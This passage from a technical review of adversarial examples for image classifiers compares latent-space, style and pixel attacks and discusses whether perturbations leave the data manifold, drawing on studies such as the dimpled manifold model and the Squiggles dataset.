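An attacker using a diffusion model can perturb several things, including the starting noise, the partly denoised latent code at a later step and the text prompt's embedding. The model settles an image's broad layout early and fills in detail later, so the step at which the attacker intervenes affects which features change, much as the choice of layer does in StyleGAN.

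DiffAttack and ACA both change a diffusion model's latent code, but in the 2025 tests by Fazlija and colleagues, DiffAttack mainly damaged textures and lettering while ACA redrew the whole picture. We therefore can't predict which features an attack will change just from knowing that it is diffusion-based.

The 2026 attack by Shaar and colleagues perturbs an autoencoder's code, in which each position covers a small region of the picture. Turning an object would require coordinated changes at many positions. The attack also penalises large pixel changes, which discourages moving sharp outlines. Such an attack should therefore favour local changes in colour and texture over changes in orientation.

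### Style statistics inside a classifier

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, changed style in something close to the everyday sense. They did not use a generator's latent code. Instead, they passed a photograph through the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, and altered the mean and spread of each feature map:

new map = e^a × (map − mean) + e^b × mean,

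where the attack chooses a and b for each map, within a limit. A second network, the decoder, then turned the altered maps back into a picture. Xu and colleagues had trained it on pairs of photographs from the same class, treating the differences between the two as differences of style.

StyleGAN performs almost the same arithmetic, but with a different effect. The maps from VGG-19 already contain the layout of a finished photograph. Rescaling a map strengthens or weakens a feature wherever it occurs, but leaves the pattern of high and low values in place. The attack can therefore make colours more vivid or outlines sharper, but it can't easily rotate the object. StyleGAN's first layers don't yet contain a finished layout, so the scales there help determine what the later layers generate.

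Some pixel values changed by 121 to 192 steps in the examples that Xu and colleagues printed. Even so, when people saw an original and an altered picture for three seconds and had to choose the realistic one, they chose the altered one 41.9 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell. People preferred the style changes to the latent attack by Stutz and colleagues in 73 per cent of pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute this preference to the latent attack's failure to separate an object's essential features from secondary ones such as colour.

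### Why OM-PGD has no control for style or orientation

OM-PGD is designed to raise the classifier's loss by changing each coordinate of the latent code by at most η. This limit is the same for every layer's part of the code, and the formula has no term for colour, shape or orientation.

The sign step makes it likely that several features will change together. Suppose the gradient entries for the first four layers of the W+ code have an average size of 0.001, and those for the last six have an average size of 0.004. With η = 0.02, the linear approximation gives these increases in loss:

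first four layers: 2,048 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04

last six layers: 3,072 × 0.004 × 0.02 ≈ 0.25

Perturbing the coordinates for the later layers does six times as much damage, but those for the early layers still move by up to 0.02 each, so the object may turn slightly even though changes in colour and texture cause most of the error.

In an extreme case of moving every coordinate, Karras and colleagues reflected the code of a generated face through the average code, producing what they call an "anti-face". Viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring and hair length often flipped together, and so did gender in many cases. OM-PGD makes much smaller changes and chooses each sign separately, but nothing in the method keeps a particular feature fixed either.

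It would be easy to add a control. To restrict OM-PGD to certain layers, an attacker can start the other layers' entries of λ at zero and multiply each step by a mask m:

λₜ₊₁ = Clip_η[λₜ + η_iter · m ⊙ sign(∇L)],

where m is 1 for the coordinates that may change and 0 for the rest. Allowing only layers 9 to 14 would give something close to a colour and texture attack. This requires a W+ code, because a plain w code feeds the same 512 numbers to every layer. To change only orientation, the attacker would need a latent direction n that turns the object, and would set λ = t·n and search over the single number t.

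Without such a control, which features change depends on the generator, the classifier and the perturbation budget. The generator determines which changes are possible. For example, Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked programs that label every pixel of a scene, using a generator that produces images from a map of where each object is. The map stayed fixed, and perturbing the generator's scales and shifts altered only fine details that people could barely see. The classifier's weaknesses determine which of the possible changes raise the loss, as in the experiments by Dunn and colleagues. The budget limits how far the changes go.

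### Entangled features

Two features are entangled if a change meant for one also changes the other. This often happens because the features appear together in the training pictures. If most people with glasses in the training photographs are older, a generator may learn a latent direction that adds both glasses and wrinkles. Joshi and colleagues found networks with several attribute controls hard to train for this reason, and concluded that attributes can't be perfectly separated in practice. Their "nose shape" control may therefore have changed more than noses, which would help explain why it was so effective.

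Suppose n₁ is a latent direction for glasses and n₂ one for age, both of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A step of length 1 along n₁ also moves the code by 0.6 along n₂. Moving along n₁ − 0.6n₂, which is perpendicular to n₂, adds glasses without ageing the face, but the same change in glasses then takes a step 1.25 times as long. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to take the longer step, and the change in age may even help.

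Entanglement matters most when one of the features helps to define the true class. When Poursaeed and colleagues attacked the male–female classifier, some men lost their beards and some women's faces became more masculine. In 2021, they rejected another group's suggestion that coarse changes might depend on the label, arguing that such changes don't affect the label. Their user study covered only scenes, cars and cats, so it didn't test this claim for faces.

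### Measuring which features changed

LPIPS and similar metrics measure how much a picture has changed, but not which features have changed. To measure the change in a particular feature, researchers can run a separate attribute classifier on the picture before and after the attack and compare the two scores.

Karras and colleagues used 40 such classifiers to study StyleGAN's latent space. They generated 200,000 faces, labelled each for attributes such as gender, and kept the half with the most confident labels for each attribute. They then fitted a flat boundary in latent space to separate faces with the attribute from faces without it. Their separability score combines the uncertainty that remains for all 40 attributes, and a perfect score is 1. StyleGAN's w codes scored 3.79, compared with 10.78 for the codes of an older type of generator. A good score means that each attribute has a reasonably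 consistent latent direction, but these directions may not be independent. The boundaries for glasses and age, for example, could both be sharp and nearly parallel.

For a latent perturbation λ and an attribute direction n of length 1, the dot product n · λ measures how far the perturbation moves the code along that direction. A W+ perturbation whose 7,168 entries are all 0.02 or −0.02 has a length of about 1.69. If the signs are random, n · λ has a standard deviation of only 0.02. A value of 0.3 for orientation would be 15 times that, which is strong evidence that the attack turned the object systematically. But that movement would make up only about 3 per cent of the perturbation's squared length, so many other features could also have changed.

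The dot product describes the latent code and assumes that the direction has the same effect everywhere, so the generated image needs checking too. An attribute classifier can do this, but it is a neural network and can make the same kinds of mistake as the classifier under attack. Dunn and colleagues demonstrated this by perturbing generated faces until a classifier detected ten attributes at once, including baldness, blond hair, a moustache and a hat. When they inspected the faces themselves, they found that most had not really acquired these attributes. A classifier that was not used in the attack is more reliable, though adversarial examples often fool other classifiers as well.

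Measurements are more reliable when people answer a specific question, such as which way the dog is facing, or when the images have known settings. In the FONTS dataset of Stutz and colleagues, for example, researchers know exactly how much an attack changes each of a letter's transformation numbers. A similar analysis of OM-ImageNet would require measuring orientation and colour before and after OM-PGD, and comparing the changes with those caused by random latent perturbations of the same size.

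## Distance from the manifold and what it explains

The projection of an attacked image x̃ is the nearest point on the manifold, π(x̃). The distance between the two is

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂.

The four-pixel generator makes this easy to calculate, because all its images lie in a flat plane spanned by the patterns a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). PGD changed the image by δ = ε(1, −1, 1, −1). The dot product a · δ is 0, so none of this change lies along a. The dot product b · δ is −2ε, and b · b is 5, so the part in the plane is

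δ_on = (−2ε/5) b = ε(0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6),

and the part outside it is

δ_off = δ − δ_on = ε(0.4, −1.2, 1.2, −0.4).

These two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole step: 4ε² = 0.8ε² + 3.2ε². The attacked image is therefore √3.2 ε ≈ 1.8ε from the plane. OM-PGD's step is a mix of a and b, so its attacked image is at distance zero.

The part outside the plane also causes most of the increase in loss. PGD raises the loss by 3.3ε, of which 2.52ε comes from δ_off and 0.78ε from δ_on.

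A random direction in this four-dimensional space has, on average, half its squared length in the two-dimensional plane, whereas PGD's step has only a fifth, so this classifier's gradient moves PGD away from the plane more than chance would. This comparison with chance matters much more for real images, which have far more pixels than the manifold has dimensions, because a random direction then already points almost entirely off the manifold.

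### Distances on FONTS and EMNIST

Stutz and colleagues measured the distance to the manifold for 4,377 pixel attacks on FONTS, a dataset of letters drawn by a program. They held the letter and font fixed and searched for the six transformation values that produced the image closest to the attacked one. The search almost always returned the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

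Random noise would have given almost the same result, however. The surface for one letter in one font has six dimensions and the images have 784 pixels, so about 99.6 per cent of a random perturbation's length would be perpendicular to the surface. The experiment shows that PGD's images are off the manifold, but not that the classifier caused PGD to move them there.

EMNIST's handwritten characters have no such program, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image. They took the 50 nearest training images, treated the differences between them and the test image as tangent directions, and projected the perturbation onto the flat space that these directions span. For 3,837 pixel attacks, the distance to this space was again close to the full length of the perturbation. The 667 examples from their latent attack were closer to the space.

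Fifty neighbours give a crude approximation, because the real manifold curves and the neighbours may not capture every way a character can vary. In a second version of the test, Stutz and colleagues centred the flat space on the average of the neighbours instead of on the test image. Unaltered test images then had a nonzero distance from the space, which gives a baseline for the approximation's error. The images PGD produced were still clearly farther from it. The calculation requires both the original image and the attacked one, so nobody could use it to detect attacks.

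They also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle. Suppose training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near an image. A small step of length s in a tangent direction t changes the loss by s(∇L · t). This change must be zero for every tangent direction, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

The argument depends on the loss being constant along the manifold. If a latent attack can find an adversarial example nearby, the loss must rise somewhere on the way to it, and the gradient there has a component tangent to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found such examples, so the gradient can only be approximately perpendicular to the manifold.

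### The dimpled manifold model

Distance alone doesn't explain why a short step off the manifold changes the label. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation based on the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one class to another.

In the dimpled manifold model, the manifold is pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue training images arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. A network trained on such data learned a decision boundary that lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow bulges, called "dimples", that dipped slightly below the red images and rose slightly above the blue ones. One might have expected the boundary to pass through the sheet as vertical walls between the squares.

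According to the model, training has two phases. In the first, the decision boundary starts in a random position and each misclassified image pulls it towards the manifold, so it soon lies close to the whole manifold. In the second, it bends more slowly to pass on the correct side of each image. No training images lie above or below the manifold, so training doesn't constrain how the network classifies points there.

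A simple formula shows why the dimples can be shallow. Let p be a position on the sheet and h the height above it, and suppose the classifier's output is

f(p, h) = u(p) + s·h,

where a positive output means "red" and a negative one means "blue". On the sheet itself h is 0, so the labels depend only on u. The boundary lies where f is zero, at h = −u(p)/s. If u is 1 at a red image and s is 100, the boundary is 0.01 below that image. An attacker can cross it by moving down slightly more than 0.01, even if the nearest blue image is a distance of 1 away along the sheet. A steep vertical slope lets the network separate the colours with little bending, but it also leaves every image close to the boundary.

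This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and why they don't resemble the target class. An attack that gets a cat classified as guacamole doesn't need to add anything green, because it moves at right angles to the direction of real guacamole pictures. In n dimensions, a typical unit vector at right angles to a given direction has entries of about 1/√n, which look like faint noise. The noise's appearance also depends partly on the attack. Shamir and colleagues show that PGD with an L2 limit concentrates its changes around the object's outline, unlike the sign step.

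One experiment tested the two phases on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to separate odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. The average distance from 100 random images to the boundary, measured after each pass through the training data, fell during the first few passes and then stayed about the same, as the two-phase model predicts.

### Confining PGD on or off the manifold

Shamir and colleagues then tested how much a pixel attack depends on leaving the manifold. They used autoencoders to approximate the manifolds of MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

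To find the tangent directions at an image, they changed each coordinate of its code slightly, rebuilt the image, and recorded the difference. These differences span a flat approximation of the manifold. They then ran PGD in three ways, with an L2 limit:

1. Ordinary PGD follows the whole pixel gradient.
2. On-manifold PGD projects the gradient onto the flat approximation before each step.
3. Off-manifold PGD removes that projection and follows what is left.

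Each run stopped as soon as the label changed. On-manifold PGD had to move the image much farther than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average distances were 1.87 on the manifold and 0.305 off it. Off-manifold PGD needed almost exactly the same distance as ordinary PGD:

| Dataset | Dimensions of code and image | On-manifold PGD's distance, relative to ordinary PGD | Off-manifold PGD's distance, relative to ordinary PGD |
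|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 and 3,072 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 and 150,528 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

The two attacks also changed the images in different ways. On-manifold PGD coloured one plane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird, and gave another a narrow neck and a bird's head. Off-manifold PGD left faint noise around the object. On MNIST, on-manifold PGD turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop at the top. People would also read the result as a 9, so some of the on-manifold distances measure the distance to a real change of class rather than to a mistake by the classifier.

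On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were mostly too small to see, because the same L2 length spreads over many more pixels. In one picture of a shark, the attack turned a small object in the shark's jaws orange, like a goldfish.

In a separate test, Shamir and colleagues split finished PGD perturbations into their on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The on-manifold part alone had 8 per cent of the full perturbation's effect on the classifier for MNIST, 4 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 2 per cent for ImageNet.

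### How much of this is due to chance

Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* lists a June 2021 video in which Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model. He proposed a rival "stretchy feature model" and published code for replicating the experiments.

Shamir and colleagues' own figures suggest another objection. Any attack confined to a small share of the dimensions needs a larger budget, whether or not those dimensions relate to realistic images. Under the scaling rule of Godfrey and colleagues, an attack on k random dimensions out of n needs √(n/k) times the L2 budget of an unrestricted attack. The rule gives 7 times for MNIST, 4.9 times for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 times for ImageNet, while on-manifold PGD needed 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70 times. On MNIST and ImageNet, attacking on the manifold therefore took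 a smaller budget than the rule predicts for a random subspace of the same dimension.

A revised version of the paper compares the direction of the perturbations with random vectors, and the pattern is the same. The table converts its average length ratios into approximate shares of squared length:

| Dataset | On-manifold share of a PGD perturbation (%) | Share for a random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
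| MNIST | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Shamir and colleagues note the MNIST result and suggest that it arises because even a linear classifier can sort these digits well.

Under the linear approximation, their three measurements all depend on q, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies on the manifold. An L2 attack that follows the gradient gets a share q of its effect from its on-manifold part. Confining the attack to the manifold multiplies the required distance by 1/√q, and confining it to the other dimensions multiplies it by 1/√(1 − q). For CIFAR-10, with q = 0.032, these formulas give 3.2 per cent, 5.6 and 1.02, while the measured values were 4 per cent, 6.23 and 1.01. The three tests therefore largely measure q, so they shouldn't count as independent support for the model.

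Synthetic images gave stronger evidence that classifiers can push attacks off the manifold far more than chance would. Shamir and colleagues used three formulas to generate images with 3,072 values from random codes of 128 numbers, and divided the codes into two classes with a flat boundary. The first PGD step was 33 times as long as its on-manifold part with a trigonometric formula and 18 times as long with a polynomial formula, compared with 4.9 times for a step in a random direction.

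With a linear formula, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, since a flat boundary can separate the classes without any dimples. A data manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space is therefore not enough to produce off-manifold attacks, because the manifold's shape and how the network learns also matter.

### Squiggles

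A fairer test of whether leaving the manifold causes the vulnerability would use an exact manifold and a classifier that has had ample opportunity to learn it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built the Squiggles dataset for this purpose. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier has to predict whether the curve crosses itself.

A program turns a latent code into 100 points on the curve and draws the image from those points. The points also determine the correct label, so Kindermans and Staats could recompute it after every latent attack. In the version they analysed most, the code has 1,200 numbers, but the image depends only on the two coordinates of each point. The manifold therefore has at most 200 dimensions, in a pixel space of 3,600 dimensions.

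They trained a ResNet-34 on about 66 million images, some 55 times as many as ImageNet has, showing it each image only once. It labelled 98.75 per cent of test images correctly. They then ran PGD on the latent codes with nine L2 limits, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging limit, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8 per cent. Pixel PGD with an L2 limit of 0.15, a change people could hardly see, reduced it to 12.86 per cent. The error rate after the latent attack, 5.2 per cent, was thus more than 90 per cent lower than the 87.1 per cent after the pixel attack.

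The two limits have different units, but this doesn't undermine the result, because the latent attack did no better when Kindermans and Staats raised its limit far beyond the most damaging value. Larger steps often added or removed a crossing in the curve, which changed its true class, and the new curve could be easier to classify than the original.

The few errors on the manifold also seem more forgivable. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image's code was from the nearest code with a different true class. This distance was within 0.01875 for 6 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 53 per cent of the images the classifier misclassified without any attack. Errors from the latent attack fell in between, and often showed curves that people also found ambiguous. Pixel attacks succeeded on images at any distance, including curves with large, obvious loops.

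Kindermans and Staats then tested whether training on the region around the data weakens a pixel attack, as it should if the attack works by moving images away from the training data. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to the training images. This noise has a typical L2 length of √3,600 × 0.08 = 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 lies well inside the region it covers. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent.

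This supports the off-manifold explanation, with some reservations. When Kindermans and Staats split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, the off-manifold part still accounted for most of their effect, even though the perturbations now concentrated on meaningful areas of the image. PGD perturbations also remained much more harmful than random noise of the same length, so training on random examples from a region doesn't make every point in it safe.

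### On-manifold attacks that work better

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that on-manifold attacks fool classifiers more often than off-manifold ones, and argue that the off-manifold explanation is incomplete. They approximated the manifold in two ways, and the results from each need to be considered separately.

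Their latent attack works like OM-PGD, with generators that receive the class label so that the true class is less likely to change. Against ordinarily trained classifiers, it left the following accuracy:

| Dataset | No attack (%) | Pixel PGD (%) | Latent PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| ImageNet | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. For an ordinarily trained classifier, Xiao and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that it was also stronger on ImageNet. Those figures are the same as Lin and colleagues' results on OM-ImageNet.

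The limits on the two attacks aren't comparable either. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used 8/255 for pixels and 0.1 for latent coordinates, choosing the latent limit based on the quality of the generated images. They acknowledge that the attacked images can be far from the originals.

Their second attack avoids this problem. They computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of one class's training images, which give the directions in pixel space along which those images vary most and least. They treated the high-variance directions as on-manifold and the low-variance ones as off-manifold, and ran PGD within each group under the same L2 limit. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD reduced accuracy to 12 per cent using the 500 highest-variance directions, 22 per cent using the 500 lowest-variance directions, and 5.27 per cent using all 3,072.

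For an adversarially trained classifier, Xiao and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.74 per cent under the low-variance attack and 66.43 per cent under the high-variance attack, with 1,000 directions in each group. These figures would contradict their conclusion that the high-variance attack is stronger, so they may have listed the two in the wrong order.

### Why the results differ

Comparing 500 directions with 500 others is fair in the sense that both attacks have the same number of dimensions and the same budget. It shows that a typical high-variance direction is more useful to an attacker than one of the lowest-variance directions. But a real pixel attack can combine small gains from all the off-manifold directions, not just 500 of them.

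Suppose the loss gradient has an entry of 2 along each of the 500 high-variance directions of a CIFAR-10 image, and an entry of 1 along each of the other 2,572. Under an L2 limit of ε, the most an attack can add to the loss is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

| Directions available | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 500 with high variance | √(500 × 2²) ε ≈ 45ε |
| 500 with low variance | √500 ε ≈ 22ε |
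| all 2,572 with low variance | √2,572 ε ≈ 51ε |
| all 3,072 | √(2,000 + 2,572) ε ≈ 68ε |

The high-variance attack is much stronger than an attack on the same number of low-variance directions, as Xiao and colleagues found, but weaker than an attack that can use all the low-variance directions. If the manifold had 128 dimensions, as in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap would be wider, with the on-manifold attack gaining 23ε and the off-manifold attack at least 54ε. The two studies are compatible because Xiao and colleagues compare equal numbers of directions, while Shamir and colleagues compare the whole manifold with everything outside it.

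Studies also differ in what they mean by "on-manifold". A flat space of 500 high-variance directions contains many images that no camera would produce, and it has many more dimensions than most estimates give for the manifold. These directions are mostly smooth patterns, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Xiao and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the difference between smooth and grainy perturbations more than the difference between realistic and unrealistic images.

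The gap between Squiggles and the CIFAR-10 latent attack is also partly due to training data. The Squiggles classifier was trained on 66 million images with exact labels, so it made few mistakes on the manifold for an attack to find. When Kindermans and Staats trained it on about 33,000 images instead, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 89.35 per cent. CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained on 50,000 images of much more varied things. Stutz and colleagues found that their latent attack succeeded less often as more training images reduced the ordinary error rate, which fits this explanation.

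Squiggles has an exact manifold and recomputes the true class. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has neither advantage, so some of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 may come from images that the generator draws badly or that now belong to a different class. Giving the generator a label makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier without leaving the manifold, but off-manifold attacks usually need a much smaller change to the image. The Squiggles results suggest that enough clean data can remove most on-manifold errors while leaving the off-manifold ones in place.

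### Errors on a high-dimensional manifold

Vulnerability can also arise within the manifold itself. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a classifier that has to tell apart two concentric high-dimensional spheres, each a manifold with only one dimension fewer than the space around it. They showed that if the classifier misclassifies a small, constant fraction of a sphere, a typical point on that sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√d of an error, where d is the number of dimensions.

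The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Suppose the sphere has a radius of 1 and the classifier errs only on a cap around the north pole that covers 0.1 per cent of the surface. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so the edge of the cap is at a height of about 3.1/√d. A typical point, near the equator, has to move roughly that far to reach an error:

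| Dimensions d | Distance to an error covering 0.1% of the sphere |
|---|---|
| 44 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.14 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 |

With 50,000 dimensions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the distance to a mistake is at most about 1.4 per cent of the radius for half of all points, and at most about 2.3 per cent for almost all of them. The whole path from a point to the mistake can stay on the manifold.

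How much this explains about photographs depends on the dimension of their manifold. If it is between 26 and 43, as Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, the first row applies, and 0.47 is not a small perturbation. The image manifold also isn't a sphere, and errors may cluster in difficult regions instead of lying close to every image, as they did on Squiggles. Kindermans and Staats add that points on high-dimensional spheres don't correspond to anything people can see, so it makes no sense to ask whether a change to one is imperceptible.

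### The gap between data and pixel dimensions

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study data that have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. They prove that, for two-layer neural networks, this gap doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary data but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations. They also derive how the strength of L2 and L∞ attacks depends on the gap.

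The way networks learn gives some intuition for this. Let w be the weights connecting the pixels to one first-layer unit. Each training image x changes w by some multiple of x, so if every training image lies in the same k-dimensional flat space, every update to w does too. The part of w outside that space, w_off, keeps its random initial values.

Ordinary images can't reveal this, because w_off · x is zero for all of them. But an attacker can add a perturbation along w_off. If the random weights have a typical size of σ and pixel space has D dimensions, the largest change to the unit's input is about

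εσ√(D − k) under an L2 limit, and

0.8εσ(D − k) under an L∞ limit,

where 0.8 is the average size of a bell-shaped random number with a standard deviation of 1. Doubling an image's width and height makes D four times as large. If k and σ stay the same, this doubles the effect of an L2 attack and quadruples that of an L∞ attack.

Squiggles provides a partial check. When Kindermans and Staats redrew the curves at 120 × 120 pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose to 99.59 per cent, and the strongest latent attack reduced it only to 98.62 per cent. But the classifier became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The curves were no more complicated than before, so most of the added dimensions were off the manifold.

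Shamir and colleagues' linear test seems to conflict with this reasoning. Its images lay in a flat space of 128 dimensions out of 3,072, but the attack hardly left that space. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, may explain this. No training image would push w_off back up, so it would gradually disappear. The vulnerability described in the simple argument therefore depends on the initial weights and the training method as well as the dimension gap.

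Real images usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so they don't lie in a perfectly flat space. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026) starts from this weaker assumption. It treats high-variance directions as on-manifold and low-variance ones as off-manifold, and argues that gradient descent learns the low-variance features slowly or never finishes learning them. If the high-variance features can't fully separate the classes, a classifier needs the low-variance ones to be robust, and incomplete training leaves it vulnerable.

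In a simple linear model, the speed of learning along a direction is proportional to the variance of the data along it. If one training step can almost eliminate the error along the highest-variance direction, then along a direction with a ten-thousandth of that variance, each step removes only 0.01 per cent of the remaining error. Halving that error takes about 6,900 steps, and accuracy on ordinary images may stop improving long before then.

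This account predicts that longer or better-conditioned training would make a classifier more robust, but in the dimension-gap argument, more training on the same images never changes w_off. Both accounts can be right if some directions have a little variance and others have almost none.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". This set has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concept. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the set contains vastly more images that people would not call cats than images they would. The class fills so much of pixel space that almost any picture is close to some part of it. Shamir and colleagues had described the same situation as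 vast regions of "pseudo-images" above and below the manifold.

### Which way the gradient points

Under the dimpled manifold model, training gives classifiers steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold. If so, their gradients should point away from it more than random vectors do. Peng and colleagues measured this for face classifiers in 2025, using the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and its projection onto a generator's tangent directions. This cosine is 1 if the gradient lies entirely along the manifold and about √(k/D) for a random vector, where k is the number of tangent directions and D is the dimension of the input space.

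The generator's patterns usually overlap and have different lengths, so Peng and colleagues first converted them into perpendicular directions of length 1. Without this step, the score would depend on how the generator scales its code.

For ordinarily trained classifiers, the scores were only slightly above those of random vectors, both with a small face generator and with a high-resolution StyleGAN. The scores stayed low even as the search steadily increased the classifier's confidence, so a confident classification doesn't mean that the gradient follows the manifold.

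Converted to the same scale, Shamir and colleagues' results for natural images are similar:

| Dataset | Score of PGD perturbations | Score of a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.15 |

These gradients and perturbations point mostly off the manifold, but their on-manifold component is no smaller than expected by chance, and in most cases it is slightly larger. The large number of off-manifold dimensions alone can therefore account for most of the tilt away from the manifold. Shamir and colleagues saw strong repulsion from the manifold in synthetic data, but it has not yet appeared in measurements on photographs.

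These results may not apply to adversarial attacks, because Peng and colleagues studied the reconstruction of training faces and measured gradients at generated images rather than at photographs under attack. A generator may also miss some of the real manifold's tangent directions, in which case on-manifold parts of the gradient would look off-manifold.

Their work also suggests that the off-manifold part is less stable. When they averaged the gradients at several slightly altered copies of an image, the average aligned better with the manifold, evidently because the off-manifold parts varied more from copy to copy and partly cancelled. They also raised the alignment by training a classifier with an extra term that rewards it, so having many pixels doesn't make a low score unavoidable.

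### Whether off-manifold components transfer

Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others. This transfer would be surprising if off-manifold behaviour were just an accident of one network's random starting weights, because other networks start with different weights. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main mystery that their model leaves open, and they hope the shared shape of the data manifold will help to explain it.

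Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that the off-manifold part of a perturbation is mostly specific to the classifier the attacker used to make it. Near the manifold, different classifiers have learned from similar images, so their decision boundaries partly coincide. Farther away, nothing makes the boundaries coincide, so a perturbation that drifts off the manifold may cross the boundary of the attacker's classifier but miss another's.

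The attack passes the altered image through an "anchoring" operation before each gradient calculation to suppress the off-manifold part of the perturbation. It also learns a good starting perturbation by averaging over slightly varied copies of the first classifier. In tests on 12 other classifiers, it improved the transfer of ten existing attacks. It changed the internal responses of other classifiers more than a strong combination of earlier methods did, by 33 per cent more for convolutional networks and about twice as much for transformers.

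These gains are limited evidence about the manifold, because the anchoring operation is often just resizing the image or storing its colours with less precision. Liu and colleagues describe such operations as approximations and don't claim that the operations find the nearest realistic image. Earlier attacks used random resizing to improve transfer without reference to manifolds. The learned starting perturbation also contributes to the gains, so the overall improvement doesn't measure how well off-manifold components transfer.

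The result agrees with Poursaeed and colleagues' finding that style changes made with StyleGAN transferred better than noise changes. In both cases, however, the more transferable perturbations were also coarser, which could be why they transferred better.

A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues complicates the idea that off-manifold noise is specific to one network. They used one classifier to turn each training picture into an adversarial example of another class, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with that other class as the label. A slightly altered cat, for instance, might be labelled "dog". The new classifier still labelled many unaltered pictures correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that help to predict the class, although people don't notice them.

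Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first classifier's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε. The new classifier has to put the lowered cats on the guacamole side and the raised guacamole on the cat side, so it bends its boundary to pass ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole. That boundary is ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, where the first classifier had it. The new classifier therefore labels the unaltered pictures correctly without having learned anything that looks like a cat.

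This explanation relies on the second network learning from the first one's perturbations, so it works even if the two would have behaved differently off the manifold. But it doesn't explain why an attack fools a classifier that has never seen such perturbations. The patterns proposed by Ilyas and colleagues could explain that, since two networks trained on similar photographs might both find them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to comments, they accept that high dimensionality, overfitting to a limited sample and other causes can also make classifiers vulnerable, and say they never claimed the dataset was solely responsible.

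A more direct test would split PGD perturbations into their on-manifold and off-manifold parts, scale both to the same length, and try each on classifiers not used to make them. Also testing random perturbations and smooth off-manifold ones of the same length would help separate the effect of the manifold from that of coarseness.

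## When a latent perturbation leaves the real manifold or changes the true class

Calling a latent perturbation "on-manifold" assumes that the generator produces only realistic images and that the attacked image keeps its original class. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, perturbing the latent code of a 5 can produce a smudge that nobody would write, which violates the first assumption, or a well-formed 6, which violates the second.

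### The generator's surface and the real manifold

Let M be the data manifold and M̂ the surface of images that a generator can draw. M̂ may contain unrealistic images, and M may contain realistic images that the generator can't draw. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) measures the gap with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest geometric error between the two surfaces:

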